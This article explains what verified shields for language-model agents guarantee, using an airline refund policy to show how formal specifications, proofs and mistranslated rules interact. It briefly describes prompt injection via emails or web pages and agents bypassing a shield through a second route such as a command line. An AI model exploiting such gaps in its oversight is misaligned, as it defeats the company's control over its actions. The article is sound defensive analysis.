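# What a verified shield assures when its usage policy was mistranslated

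## What a shield is and what its proof establishes

A language-model agent is a language model with access to software tools. The model uses a tool by emitting a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments ("pay refund 17", "look up booking K4T"), and the surrounding software carries it out. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the setting as a backbone model, a set of tools, an environment such as a database that the tools read and change, and a trace that records each tool call with its arguments and result. The trace combined with outside events, such as a customer's reply, forms the history, which is the sequence of actions and events so far.

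A company's usage policy sets out, in ordinary language, what an agent may, must and must not do when, for example, it pays out money or changes bookings. Companies have usually applied the policy by appending it to the model's instructions. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) call this a "best-effort" strategy in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*. The model may not follow the rules, and a hostile message hidden in an email or a web page can lead it to break them.

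A shield is a program between an agent and its tools that decides, in place of the model, whether to allow or block each proposed action. It cannot read the usage policy as a person would, so someone first has to translate the policy into logical rules, called the formal specification. Because the shield is ordinary deterministic software, its designers can prove theorems about it. A proof that the shield enforces its formal specification, given stated assumptions, is a guarantee relative to that specification, whatever the specification contains.

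The idea is much older than language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch the steps of a running program and terminate it when it is about to break a security policy. These mechanisms include firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems. One of his example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Such monitors are well established in reinforcement learning, where they are called shields. A shield monitors the actions that a trained controller proposes and blocks those that violate a formal specification (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, *MENTOR*, 2026).

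### An airline's refund rules as a formula

Airline customer service is a favourite test bed for this work. The policy text that Zwerdling and colleagues compile into guard code lets a customer cancel within 24 hours of booking, or at any time if the airline cancelled the flight, makes other cancellations of cheap fares depend on travel insurance, and demands the customer's explicit confirmation first. A smaller policy of the same kind, for an airline's service agent that handles refunds, has three rules:

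1. The agent may pay a refund only after the customer has confirmed that refund.
2. A refund above $200 also needs a supervisor's approval, unless the airline cancelled the flight.
3. If someone reports a payment as fraudulent, the agent must freeze the account at once.

Rules 1 and 2 translate into a single formula over the history:

> ∀r: pay(r) → [ ONCE confirm(r) ∧ ( amount(r) ≤ 200 ∨ ONCE approve(r) ∨ ONCE cancelled(flight(r)) ) ]

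Here r stands for one refund, with its own number, booking, recipient and amount, and the payment system pays each number at most once. The symbol ∀ means "for every", so the formula covers all refunds. The event pay(r) is the agent's call to pay refund r. The arrow → means "only if", so whenever pay(r) is the newest event, everything in the square brackets must be true. ONCE is an operator of temporal logic, which deals with order in time, and ONCE X is true when X happened at some point in the history. The events confirm(r) and approve(r) are the customer's confirmation and the supervisor's approval of refund r, amount(r) is its size in dollars, flight(r) is the flight on its booking, and cancelled(f) is the airline's cancellation of flight f. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

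The part before ∧ is rule 1. The part in round brackets is rule 2, with "needs approval unless" rewritten as three alternatives, at least one of which must be true: the refund is small, a supervisor approved it, or the airline cancelled the flight. The position of the brackets matters because the exception for cancelled flights applies only to rule 2, so a cancelled flight removes the need for approval but not for confirmation.

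Suppose a customer has confirmed refund 17, for $350, on a flight that the airline cancelled. When the agent proposes to pay it, the history contains both the confirmation and the cancellation, so the shield allows the call. If the flight had departed as planned, all three alternatives would be false, and the shield would block the call until a supervisor approved refund 17. If the agent instead proposes to pay refund 18, for $90, which nobody has confirmed, the amount is small enough to satisfy rule 2, but the shield blocks the call because the history contains no confirm(18).

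That last case depends on the same r appearing in pay(r) and confirm(r). Real specifications also enforce such links. The formula He and colleagues give for airline cancellations requires every call to cancel a reservation to come after a check that none of its flights has flown, and the two calls must carry the same reservation number. Anand and colleagues track each route separately for the same reason, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

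### Why blocking cannot enforce rule 3

Rule 3 is an obligation, a clause that requires an action. Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, in *On Obligations*, distinguish obligations from provisions, which are conditions on the past or present. Rules 1 and 2 are provisions. When the agent asks to pay, the shield can look up everything that matters for the decision because it has already happened. When fraud is reported, the freeze that Rule 3 requires has not happened yet. If the agent then proposes nothing, it breaks the rule without making a call that the shield could block.

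*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this intuition into a theorem by dividing events into those that an enforcement mechanism can control and those that it can only observe. A mechanism can block a login or a payment, but it can only observe a tick of the clock. One of the paper's examples requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Rule 3 has the same form if "at once" means "within three ticks". The history "report, tick, tick, tick" still complies, because the freeze may yet come in time, so the shield must accept it. But the next event may be a fourth tick, which breaks the rule and which the shield cannot prevent. By contrast, the paper's other example, a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, is enforceable, because the mechanism only has to observe the failure and the ticks, and it can block the login.

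A designer might have the shield block every other call until the freeze has gone through. That enforces a different rule, a prohibition on any other tool call between the report and the freeze. An agent that crashes, or keeps chatting with the customer without calling any tool, obeys the prohibition but leaves the account open. MENTOR, a shield by Anand and colleagues, goes further. While an obligation is activated but unfulfilled, which they call an open duty, the shield refuses the agent's call to end the session and adds a reminder to tool results, naming a call that would make progress. This makes the freeze more likely, but the refusal lapses after a preset number of calls and the agent can ignore the reminder.

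Fully enforcing rule 3 requires a mechanism that can act by itself. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt present an approach to obligations with mechanisms that both prevent and cause actions, and the enforcer in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) can likewise command a system to perform or suppress an action. The airline would need a shield with the authority to freeze accounts itself, which would call the freeze tool as soon as a fraud report arrives. Such a shield would no longer be a filter on the agent, and a mistake in its rules could freeze the account of a customer nobody had reported.

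### What LeanGuard proves

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete proof about a blocking shield. Their shield, LeanGuard, is written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the team could run the code and also prove theorems about it. The host software intercepts each tool call before it reaches the tool and treats the call as untrusted data. A component called the adapter then takes a snapshot of the company's database and derives the facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect.

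The rules come in three kinds. A permit places an action in an authorized class, a requirement is a condition that must also hold whenever it applies, and a forbid blocks an action outright. LeanGuard combines them as follows:

> allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule failed to evaluate)

The sign ⇔ means "exactly when". The first condition yields denial by default, so an action cannot go through unless a permit holds for it, whatever the other rules contain. The last condition makes the evaluation fail-closed. If a rule needs a refund amount and the database returns nothing, LeanGuard treats this as an error and denies the call, so missing data cannot become permission through a "not" or an "or". In the airline's case, a permit would cover the refund tool, and rules 1 and 2 would each become a requirement. Sankar and colleagues describe a requirement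 as adding an obligation, but it is a condition on a call the agent has already proposed and cannot cause the agent to make one. This scheme therefore cannot express rule 3.

Under the formula, some omissions are also harder to notice than others. A forgotten permit shows up quickly because the tool stops working. A forgotten requirement raises no error, since "every requirement holds" is true when there are no requirements. The call then goes through as if the clause had never been in the usage policy.

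LeanGuard has three operators for conditions on the past: ONCE, PREVIOUS (true if the condition held at the preceding relevant event) and SINCE (true if one condition has held continuously since another event occurred). If the airline's refunds had no numbers and r meant only a booking and an amount, one confirmation would satisfy ONCE confirm(r) for any number of identical payments. The stricter condition PREVIOUS (¬pay(r) SINCE confirm(r)), where ¬ means "not", would prevent this by requiring that no payment of r has taken place since the latest confirmation. LeanGuard also guards against reuse in its records of consent, by binding each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the details on the customer's screen, and accepting it only once.

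The proof connects the evaluator, the code that runs on each call, to an independent definition of what the rules mean, written in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic. LeanLTL formulas refer to later events, whereas the rules refer to earlier ones, so the team reads the history from newest event to oldest, which turns ONCE into "eventually". They prove that for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula's LeanLTL meaning. They then extend the result to the complete decision, with its permits, requirements, forbids and error condition. Lean checks these proofs when the policy is built, so no call waits for them, and a script rejects any theorem that relies on a placeholder for a missing proof or on a nonstandard axiom.

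The admission soundness theorem states that, for every policy and every context (the proposed call, the derived facts and the history), if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the temporal-logic meaning of the combined rules. The runtime sends a call to its tool only after the call has been allowed. The "exactly when" in the underlying result matters as much as the theorem, because it establishes both soundness and transparency with respect to the Lean rules. Basin and colleagues define soundness as preventing every execution that breaks the policy, and transparency as stopping no execution that complies. LeanGuard's evaluator therefore neither allows nor denies a call by misreading the Lean rules.

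### The assumptions and the missing premise

The theorem applies to an actual refund desk only under several assumptions, which Sankar and colleagues name. The first is that the input is true. If the adapter reads flight status from a table that lists a delayed flight as cancelled, LeanGuard will apply rule 2 correctly to false data and allow a large refund without approval. Confirmations are a weak spot because the step that turns free conversation into a record of consent is not verified. In the team's experiments, a separate call to a language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent.

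Every consequential call must also pass through the shield. If an agent can reach the payment system by a second route, such as a general command line, the shield does not control what the agent does there. Nor can the shield prevent harm the agent does through words alone, such as giving a customer false information about the refund policy, because those words never become a tool call.

The remaining assumption is that the formal specification is correct. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes the same three assumptions for its shield, FORGE, which uses rules in the database language Datalog. The monitor must intercept actions before they take effect, the facts supplied to it must be faithful, and the policy must match what the user intends. The paper adds that an unsafe action permitted by the policy itself "falls outside our guarantee".

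Suppose the first two assumptions hold. Let S be the set of histories that the shielded system can produce, F the set that the formal specification allows, and P the set that the usage policy allows. A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B.

> Proved: S ⊆ F
>
> Wanted: S ⊆ P
>
> Missing: F ⊆ P

The proof shows that the system satisfies the specification, but the airline wants to know that it satisfies the policy. That follows only if whatever satisfies the specification also satisfies the policy, which no theorem about LeanGuard establishes. Suppose the translator typed 2000 instead of 200 in rule 2. Admission soundness would still hold, because it is a theorem about every policy. The shield would then consistently enforce a rule that lets the agent pay $1,900 on its own authority.

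The histories in F that are not in P form the wrongly allowed set. Here it contains every history in which the agent pays a confirmed refund of more than $200 and at most $2,000 without approval and without a cancelled flight. The premise F ⊆ P is true exactly when the wrongly allowed set is empty. The airline could get what it wants even if the premise is false. For example, an agent that never proposes a refund above $150 complies with rule 2 under either threshold. But that compliance depends on the agent's behavior, and the airline installed the shield to avoid relying on it.

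Schneider pointed out that a mechanism that enforces a policy also enforces any weaker policy that follows from it, so a specification stricter than the usage policy still satisfies the premise F ⊆ P. Two of LeanGuard's rules are stricter than the benchmark policy they formalize, which the premise allows. Schneider also warned that a stronger policy can have serious drawbacks, giving the extreme case of a policy that allows no executions. For the airline, a shield that blocked every call would always meet rules 1 and 2 but would never pay a refund. It would also block the freeze that rule 3 requires within a time limit, so a stricter specification ensures compliance with the policy's prohibitions but not with its requirements.

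Nobody can prove F ⊆ P in Lean while P is defined only by a document in English. Stating the premise formally would require a formal definition of P, which would be another translation of the same document. LeanGuard's developers instead used a language model to draft the rules for three customer-service domains, and people reviewed and corrected them. The final version has 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. The rules cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and the developers acknowledge that the proofs do not catch errors or omissions in the translation.

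### What "verified" can mean

Several research groups and at least one large vendor describe their rules or results as verified, but they mean different things by it. In LeanGuard, "verified" means that the decision procedure, the code that returns "allow" or "deny", provably agrees with the meaning of the rules.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, apply the word "verified" to the rules themselves. Their June 2026 system performs autoformalization, which means that a language model translates natural language into formal logic. It turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into what they call "formally verified policies" in Cedar, an authorization language that Amazon Web Services released as open source. One model writes candidate rules, and two critics check them. The first critic is a deterministic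 program that looks for syntax errors, references to anything missing from the declared schema, contradictions, and vacuous rules, meaning a rule that can never block anything or a set of rules that can never allow anything. The second is a language model that judges whether the rules match the original text.

Only the first of these checks is formal, and the mistyped threshold passes it. A rule with 2000 in it is well formed, uses declared names, contradicts nothing and can block a refund of $2,500. The second critic judges whether the number should have been 200, but its judgment is only one model's assessment of another model's work. Cedar is also stateless, so it has no history over which to evaluate ONCE. Another component has to record the confirmation and supply it with each request. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

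Amazon's own product, Automated Reasoning checks, applies its mathematical guarantee to individual verdicts. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts a policy model made up of variables and if-then rules. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into those variables. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements are consistent, then tests the answer against the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound "if the translation is correct" and says the translation may contain errors. A verdict of VALID covers only what the translation captured. In the documentation's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The verdict may be VALID if the policy model has no variable for whether the note is fake.

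These checks apply to statements, and according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* they run only in detect mode, returning findings for the customer's own software to act on. They are therefore not a shield. If the policy model contained the mistyped threshold and the airline's chatbot told a passenger that a $1,900 refund needs no supervisor, the solver could correctly derive VALID from the wrong rule.

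SOTERIA, by He and colleagues, uses "shield" in yet another way. The agent writes a plan before it calls any tool, and an automated verifier checks that every path through the plan meets the specification. This check can enforce some requirements that blocking cannot, because it can reject a plan that omits a required later step. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also blocks offending calls. A language model drafted the specification, and the researchers then compared the draft with the policy by hand, clause by clause.

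## What counts as a mistranslation

The formal specification allows a set of histories F, and the usage policy allows a set P. A translation is correct when F = P, which is a stronger condition than the missing premise F ⊆ P. An over-restrictive error leaves a history in P out of F, so the shield blocks something the policy permits. An under-restrictive error puts a history in F that is not in P, so the shield allows something the policy forbids.

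Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, judge model-written formulas by the same two inclusions. They call a formula sound if it admits only intended behavior (F ⊆ P) and complete if it admits all intended behavior (P ⊆ F). *SpecRL* (2026) and *Intent Formalization* (2026), two papers on program specifications, reverse these terms, calling a specification sound if it never rejects what it should accept. Because a "sound" specification may be too strict in one paper and too loose in another, it is clearer to name the errors by their direction.

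A single slip can produce both errors. If the translator types ≥ instead of ≤ in rule 2, the formula exempts refunds of $200 or more from approval and requires approval for smaller ones. The shield then blocks a confirmed refund of $90 and allows a confirmed refund of $350 that no supervisor has approved.

Vacuous rules are the extreme case, and a wrong name can create one. Suppose the airline's payment tool is called issue_refund, but the formula refers to pay. No event ever matches pay(r), so the formula is true of every history and blocks nothing. If the translator instead names the tool correctly but writes confirm for an event that the airline's log records as consent, the condition can never be true, and the shield blocks every refund. *PolicyKG* (2026) reports this kind of naming error from language models that write constraints directly in SHACL, a language for checking graph data.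 The models invent property names that are not in the institution's vocabulary, so the constraints apply to no real data.

No blocking shield can enforce rule 3, so the examples below compare each translation with rules 1 and 2 and discuss rule 3 only where the mistake affects it.

### Five wrong versions of the refund rules

| Mistake | What the shield now checks | A history that reveals the error | Direction |
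|---|---|---|---|
| The translator drops the approval rule | pay(r) → ONCE confirm(r) | The customer confirms refund 17, for $350, on a flight that departed as planned. The agent pays it without approval. | Under-restrictive |
| The translator drops the exception for cancelled flights | pay(r) → [ ONCE confirm(r) ∧ ( amount(r) ≤ 200 ∨ ONCE approve(r) ) ] | The airline cancels the flight and the customer confirms refund 17. The shield blocks the payment. | Over-restrictive |
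| One confirmation counts for all later refunds | As in the correct formula, but with "ONCE confirm(q) for some refund q" in place of ONCE confirm(r) | The customer confirms refund 17. The agent pays refund 18, for $90, which nobody confirmed. | Under-restrictive |
| "Supervisor" becomes any employee | The correct formula, but approve(r) now matches any employee's approval | A baggage clerk approves refund 17 on the flight that departed, and the agent pays it. | Under-restrictive |
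| The confirmation rule covers every account change | change(x) → ONCE confirm(x), for every change x to an account | Someone reports fraud. The agent tries to freeze the account, and the shield blocks the freeze because the customer has not confirmed it. | Over-restrictive |

In a formula of the form "pay(r) only if condition", making the condition easier to satisfy enlarges F, and making it harder shrinks F. Dropping the approval rule loosens the shield because the rule is one of two requirements joined by "and". Dropping the cancelled flight tightens the shield because it is one of three alternatives joined by "or".

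The loose confirmation comes from a missing link between two events, but a missing link can also make a specification too strict. Anand and colleagues discuss a travel policy that forbids flights on routes shorter than 500 km. If the specification does not record which route a distance check was for, a check that finds one short route prohibits flights on every route. The result is too strict because the missing link widens the trigger of a ban, whereas in the refund rules it widens a condition for acting.

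The mistake about supervisors is hard to see because the formula stays the same. The error is in the code that defines the event *approve* by deciding whose approval counts. A reviewer who compares the formula with the policy line by line would find nothing wrong.

Measured against all three rules, the extended confirmation rule adds no history to F. It removes the histories in which the agent freezes an account without the customer's confirmation and leaves those in which the account stays open. Anand and colleagues count a call as safe only if some compliant way to finish the task remains after it. By that standard, a fraud report alone now puts the agent in a position from which it cannot comply, unless the customer confirms the freeze in time. The overly strict specification has therefore made a breach of the policy almost certain.

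### Why omissions can err in either direction

The effect of omitting a clause from the translation depends on the kind of clause and on how the shield handles calls that no rule mentions. LeanGuard denies such calls by default, so if the translator omits the rule that permits rebooking passengers, the shield blocks every rebooking. The same omission usually changes nothing in a shield that permits calls by default, because it allows any call that no rule forbids.

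The effect is different when the translator overlooks a prohibition, such as a ban by the airline on refunds to gift cards. Under permission by default, the shield then allows those refunds. Under denial by default, it blocks them only if no permit covers them, and a permit for the refund tool as a whole does cover them. A company that relies on denial by default to catch lost prohibitions therefore needs narrow permits.

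An exception reverses the effect of its parent clause. Rule 2 restricts payments and its exception allows some of them, so a translation that omits the exception is too strict. The clause "agents may change a booking, except after check-in" grants a permission, so omitting its exception would let the agent change bookings after check-in. Each further level of nested exceptions reverses the effect again. If the airline's exception for cancelled flights did not apply to tickets bought with vouchers, omitting only the voucher restriction would make the shield too loose.

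Dropping a condition from a rule can likewise make a policy grant or deny more access than the text does. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) loaded translated access rules into an enforcement engine from the US standards institute NIST. The engine cannot check conditions such as "after registration closes", so their first export dropped them all. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions granted more access than the text did, while prohibitions without their conditions could only deny more. The team recommends a stricter export that leaves conditional permissions out of the engine and has the application check them. With that export, the engine refused 23 of 390 test requests that it had granted before. The engine's rules are still incomplete, but the omission now leads it to refuse access rather than grant too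 much.

### Four failure modes in model-written access rules

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes four mistakes that recur when a language model translates English access rules directly into Rego, the language of the widely used authorization engine Open Policy Agent. Compiling the Rego code or checking its syntax does not reveal any of these mistakes.

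An omitted denial occurs when the policy forbids an action and the model only sets the default to "not allowed", without writing a rule that denies the action. The default still blocks the action unless another rule permits it. For example, if supervisors may approve refunds but not their own, and the model writes the permission without the denial, a supervisor can approve a refund to herself.

Dropped conditions are missing qualifiers such as "for their team" or "when assigned". Without them, a permission covers more cases than the written policy does. The model may also match subjects too broadly, for example by turning "the assigned nurse" into anyone with the role of nurse. The airline's translator made the same mistake with "supervisor".

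The remaining failure is an implicit allow-all path, which occurs when the model omits the line that sets the default to "not allowed". The engine then returns "undefined" instead of "false" for a request that matches no rule, and some software responds to "undefined" by letting the request through.

All four mistakes tend to loosen the policy, but this is partly because Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy were looking for security failures. In the same experiment, a model given a single prompt often returned no code for a valid rule. When actions are denied by default, nobody can take an action if the rule permitting it has no code, so these silent failures make the policy too restrictive.

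*PolicyKG* also describes how a model that writes constraints directly tends to lose the difference between obligations, permissions and prohibitions. This can make the shield too strict or too lax. If "the customer may choose a voucher" turns into a requirement, the shield blocks cash refunds. If "the agent must freeze the account" turns into a permission, the airline's duty disappears from the specification without any call being blocked.

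### Text, intention or prevention of harm

So far P has been a definite set, but the usage policy is a document. Palumbo and colleagues point out that when a translated policy fails validation, the cause may be an ambiguity in the source text. Calling a translation wrong therefore requires first deciding what it should be faithful to.

Suppose a customer returns a $300 ticket and asks for the money as two refunds of $150. Rule 2 requires approval for "a refund above $200", so its text permits both refunds without approval. The managers who wrote the rule probably wanted a supervisor to look at every large payout, so paying the $300 this way without approval would go against their intention. Now suppose a thief has taken over a customer's account and confirms a single $150 refund to a new card. The text permits the payment and the managers may never have thought of the case, but a shield meant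 to prevent harm should block it. The text, the managers' intention and the prevention of harm therefore define three different sets P.

Lawyers know the first two standards as textualism and purposivism. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how much such choices matter for rules about AI behavior. They adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's published rules for its model Claude and had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot replies complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest on more than half of the conversations. Telling the models how to interpret the five most disputed principles, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally made their verdicts more consistent. Many of the principles are much vaguer than a refund limit, such as one requiring replies to "indicate a desire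 solely for humanity's benefit". The results are therefore weak evidence of how often people would disagree over an airline's rules, but they do show that a rule's wording can leave the verdict to the interpreter.

Researchers judge translations by different standards. Habib and colleagues count a rule as faithful if it states what its source sentence states. Mondl and colleagues have a model check whether the rules reflect the "spirit" of the instructions. Dai and colleagues take ambiguous text to mean whatever the user has in mind, and concede that only the user knows what that is. A translation that allows the split refund would probably pass the first check and might fail the other two.

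The authors' intention is the best standard for a translation, with the text as the main evidence for it. A translator who followed only the text would have to reproduce loopholes that the policy's authors would close, and one who aimed to prevent harm would become a second author of the policy. If the airline's managers knowingly accept the risk of small fraudulent refunds to spare customers a wait, a shield that blocks those refunds mistranslates their policy, even if it prevents fraud. A policy that lets thieves through may be bad, but the managers should correct it in the policy itself rather than in the translation.

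Intention is also an imperfect standard, because the policy's authors may not have had one. Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, published an essay about this problem. *Specifications Don't Exist* describes typical conversations in which a client is asked whether a specification should allow some behavior and replies that they haven't thought about that situation. When the verifiers find that a system departs from its written requirements, the client may say that this doesn't matter, or that the team changed it six months ago. An airline's refund policy has several authors and has been amended over time, so its translator should expect similar answers.

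### Ambiguous cases in an agent-insurance study

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases from translating rules for agent insurance. An agent's provider deposits money behind a set of promises. Each promise is a program that checks the agent's log for a breach of one rule, and a user who reports a real breach receives a payout. A false alarm in this scheme corresponds to an over-restrictive error in a shield. The team formalized only rules it considered objective, such as "never send money to account 183509", and left out subjective ones, such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. Even so, it traced 7 of 22 false alarms to ambiguity in the policy.

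One rule requires an agent to read a file's content before sharing it outside the company. A user asked the agent to share a named file with an outside colleague, and the agent did so without opening it. The promise reported a breach, which is correct under the rule's wording. If the rule exists to stop agents from sharing the wrong file, its purpose was already met, because the user had chosen the file. The three language models that labelled the runs found no breach.

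Another rule tells the agent to stop and change its strategy after more than three identical calls. The rule is meant for agents stuck in a loop, but the promise also counted it as a breach when an agent reread a document several times around an edit. That case falls under the rule's wording but outside its purpose. The labelling models again labelled it as no breach, while the two human annotators labelled it a breach after discussing their disagreements.

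In an airline task, a passenger moved five reservations from business to economy class, which includes fewer free bags. Under the promise, the extra bags should have become paid. The policy has no rule about bags already on a reservation when the cabin changes, and the benchmark's solution changed only the cabin. Neither the policy's text nor any known purpose settles whether the extra bags should become paid.

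Hua and colleagues also list a case that looks like an ordinary mistranslation. A rule requires verification before a destructive action. Before archiving two chat channels, the agent checked their member counts and recent messages, but only one particular information request counted as verification under the promise. The team notes that the agent had verified, so the promise was too narrow. Ambiguity is a convenient label for disagreements between a rule and its translation, but some disagreements given that label are plain errors.

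### Whether ambiguous text can have a correct translation

The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why rules leave such cases open, a feature he called their "open texture". *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language* (Bix, 1991) explains that Hart distinguished plain cases, where people readily agree that a general term applies, from cases in a "penumbra", where there are reasons on both sides and no convention settles the question. In rule 2, "the airline cancelled the flight" plainly covers a flight that the airline removed from the schedule the day before. It is less clear whether it covers a flight that took off, turned back with an engine fault and left again the next morning under a new number.

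A skeptic can argue that if nothing settles whether a history belongs to P, then P is not a definite set and F = P has no definite meaning. Ambiguous text would then have no correct translation, and it would be pointless to call any translation incorrect.

The conclusion about incorrect translations does not follow. Let P⁺ be the histories that the policy clearly permits and P⁻ those that it clearly forbids, with the unsettled ones in neither set. Every reasonable reading of the policy permits all of P⁺ and none of P⁻. Whichever reading is right, the wrongly allowed set then lies between two limits:

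> F ∩ P⁻ ⊆ wrongly allowed set ⊆ F \ P⁺

The left side contains the histories that the specification allows and the policy clearly forbids. The right side contains every history that the specification allows except those the policy clearly permits, so it also includes the unsettled ones. A translation is definitely wrong if the left side contains any history, or if the translation blocks a history in P⁺. By this test, all five mistakes in the refund rules are definite errors. For example, no reasonable reading of "supervisor" includes every baggage clerk, and refund 17's confirmation doesn't justify paying refund 18, however the doubt about turned-back flights is resolved.

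The reply that most cases are clear is thus enough to defend the idea of a mistranslation, but it is less reassuring in practice because the number of clear cases varies a great deal. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the PDF file format, which has a maintained standard and countless implementations. Some files clearly conformed and some were clearly malicious, but the team could not tell whether the majority should count as valid. One cause was that PDF readers compete to open faulty files, and each repairs them differently. A refund policy with a few thresholds and named roles is not subject to that pressure, although staff who routinely bend the rules for angry customers may create something similar. The insurance study found seven ambiguous false alarms in 298 runs without a labelled violation, which suggests that far fewer cases are unclear there. That count is probably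 too low, since it includes only cases in which a promise reported a breach and only rules that the team had selected as objective.

Even a small number of unsettled cases can matter, because customers do not pick their requests at random. Someone who wants $2,000 without a supervisor's approval will look for cases that the policy's writers did not consider, such as split refunds. The share of clear cases in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to the share among that person's requests.

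Formal rules also remove the usual way of dealing with open texture. Hart regarded open texture as an advantage because it lets people apply a rule reasonably to situations its drafters had not foreseen. A supervisor at the refund desk can consider the turned-back flight when it occurs. A formal specification has to classify every history in advance as compliant or not, and the translator may do so without noticing that there was a choice.

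Dai and colleagues gave a model a programming task whose description didn't say what the program should return for an empty word. Among 22 valid translations into ordinary logic, 13 shared one answer for this case, and a group of only two gave the opposite answer. The researchers then had the model translate the task into two specially constructed notations. In one, eight of ten translations gave the previously rare answer, while in the other all ten gave the common one. Taken alone, each set looked like strong agreement about what the text meant. Only comparing the sets showed that the text had left the question open and that someone had to ask the user.

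## How often translations are wrong and how many errors checking finds

Language models nearly always write formal rules that a computer can parse, but the rules have the intended meaning less often. Measured rates of errors in meaning range from zero to about three quarters, depending on the text, the model and the scoring method.

### Error rates before anyone corrects the draft

The worst scores come from planning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites results from the Planetarium benchmark, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language called PDDL. GPT-4o wrote valid syntax for 96.1% of the problems, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best of the models given extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

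These figures are a poor guide to a refund policy translated today. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a planning problem lists objects, a starting situation and a goal, whereas a usage policy sets out permissions, conditions and exceptions. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. There is somewhat wider support for the finding that translations can be valid in form but wrong in meaning. Dantas and colleagues also found this in translations into temporal logic, where leading models write valid syntax more than 90% of the time but often miss the intended property.

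Access rules are closer to usage policies. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who described the four recurring failures in model-written Rego, prompted Claude once for each of 372 English access rules. It returned code for only 77, mostly the simpler ones. It got five of the eight prohibitions among them wrong (62.5%), usually because it wrote no active rule against the action. It also dropped the condition on ownership, such as "their own records", from three of the five rules that had one, and the condition on status, such as "pending", from four of nine. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few cases. Five errors in eight are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 91%.

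The same authors built a system that first splits each rule into parts such as subject, action and condition. It got seven of the eight prohibitions right and kept every ownership and status condition. The system also searches the English for ownership and status words and sends the code back to the model if the matching condition is missing. Its perfect score on those conditions therefore shows that a targeted check works on the mistakes it targets, but is little evidence of how well the system handles other conditions.

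The choice of model can matter more than the method. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), models explained 587 cloud access policies in English and then, in a fresh session, rewrote each policy from the explanation alone. A solver compared the result with the original. Models without a reasoning mode reproduced the meaning in 15.4% to 45.8% of cases. Most reasoning models managed 86.4% to 93.7%, although Claude was an outlier and the lowest score in that group was 36.0%. Errors can arise in the explanation as well as the rewriting, so the figures don't measure translation alone, but they show how quickly results from older models go out of date.

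Recent models make few mistakes when translating short, clear sentences. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, translated English requirements into temporal logic with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 and got 96.4% and 100% right on two datasets. They had first removed 48.43% of the entries from the original benchmarks. They removed 76 because the test item also appeared in the training data, 60 because the English was ambiguous, and 18 because the reference formula was wrong, trivial or unsuited to finite histories. With the ambiguous sentences left in, the system scored 87.8% and 75.8% on the same two datasets.

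Removing those ambiguous sentences is fair in a comparison of translators, because nobody can tell from the text which reading the dataset's makers preferred. But an airline's policy still has its ambiguous clauses when the translator receives it. Ordinary prompting with a few examples also averaged 93.4% and 97.4% on the cleaned data, so most of the accuracy came from the models and the clear sentences rather than the team's method.

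Saha and colleagues then tried the Virginia driving code. Its sections average 273 words and refer to one another, while the sentences in one of the cleaned benchmarks average nine words. Four model runs produced formulas with the same meaning for 86.7% of the short sentences but for 25.0% of the driving laws. After several rounds of revision, the system settled on formulas for 107 of 108 sections, and one of those formulas was vacuous. For each of the other 106, the team computed a shortest history that the formula forbids and asked people whether that history broke the law. The majority said yes in 89 cases.

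In the remaining 17 cases the formula is probably over-restrictive, meaning that it forbids something lawful. Some of these cases may only be doubtful, since the raters were told to say yes only if they were sure. The test cannot reveal under-restrictive errors, because a formula that omitted half of a section's prohibitions would still pass if the one history it produced was unlawful. The 84% is therefore closer to an upper bound on the system's accuracy than to an estimate of it.

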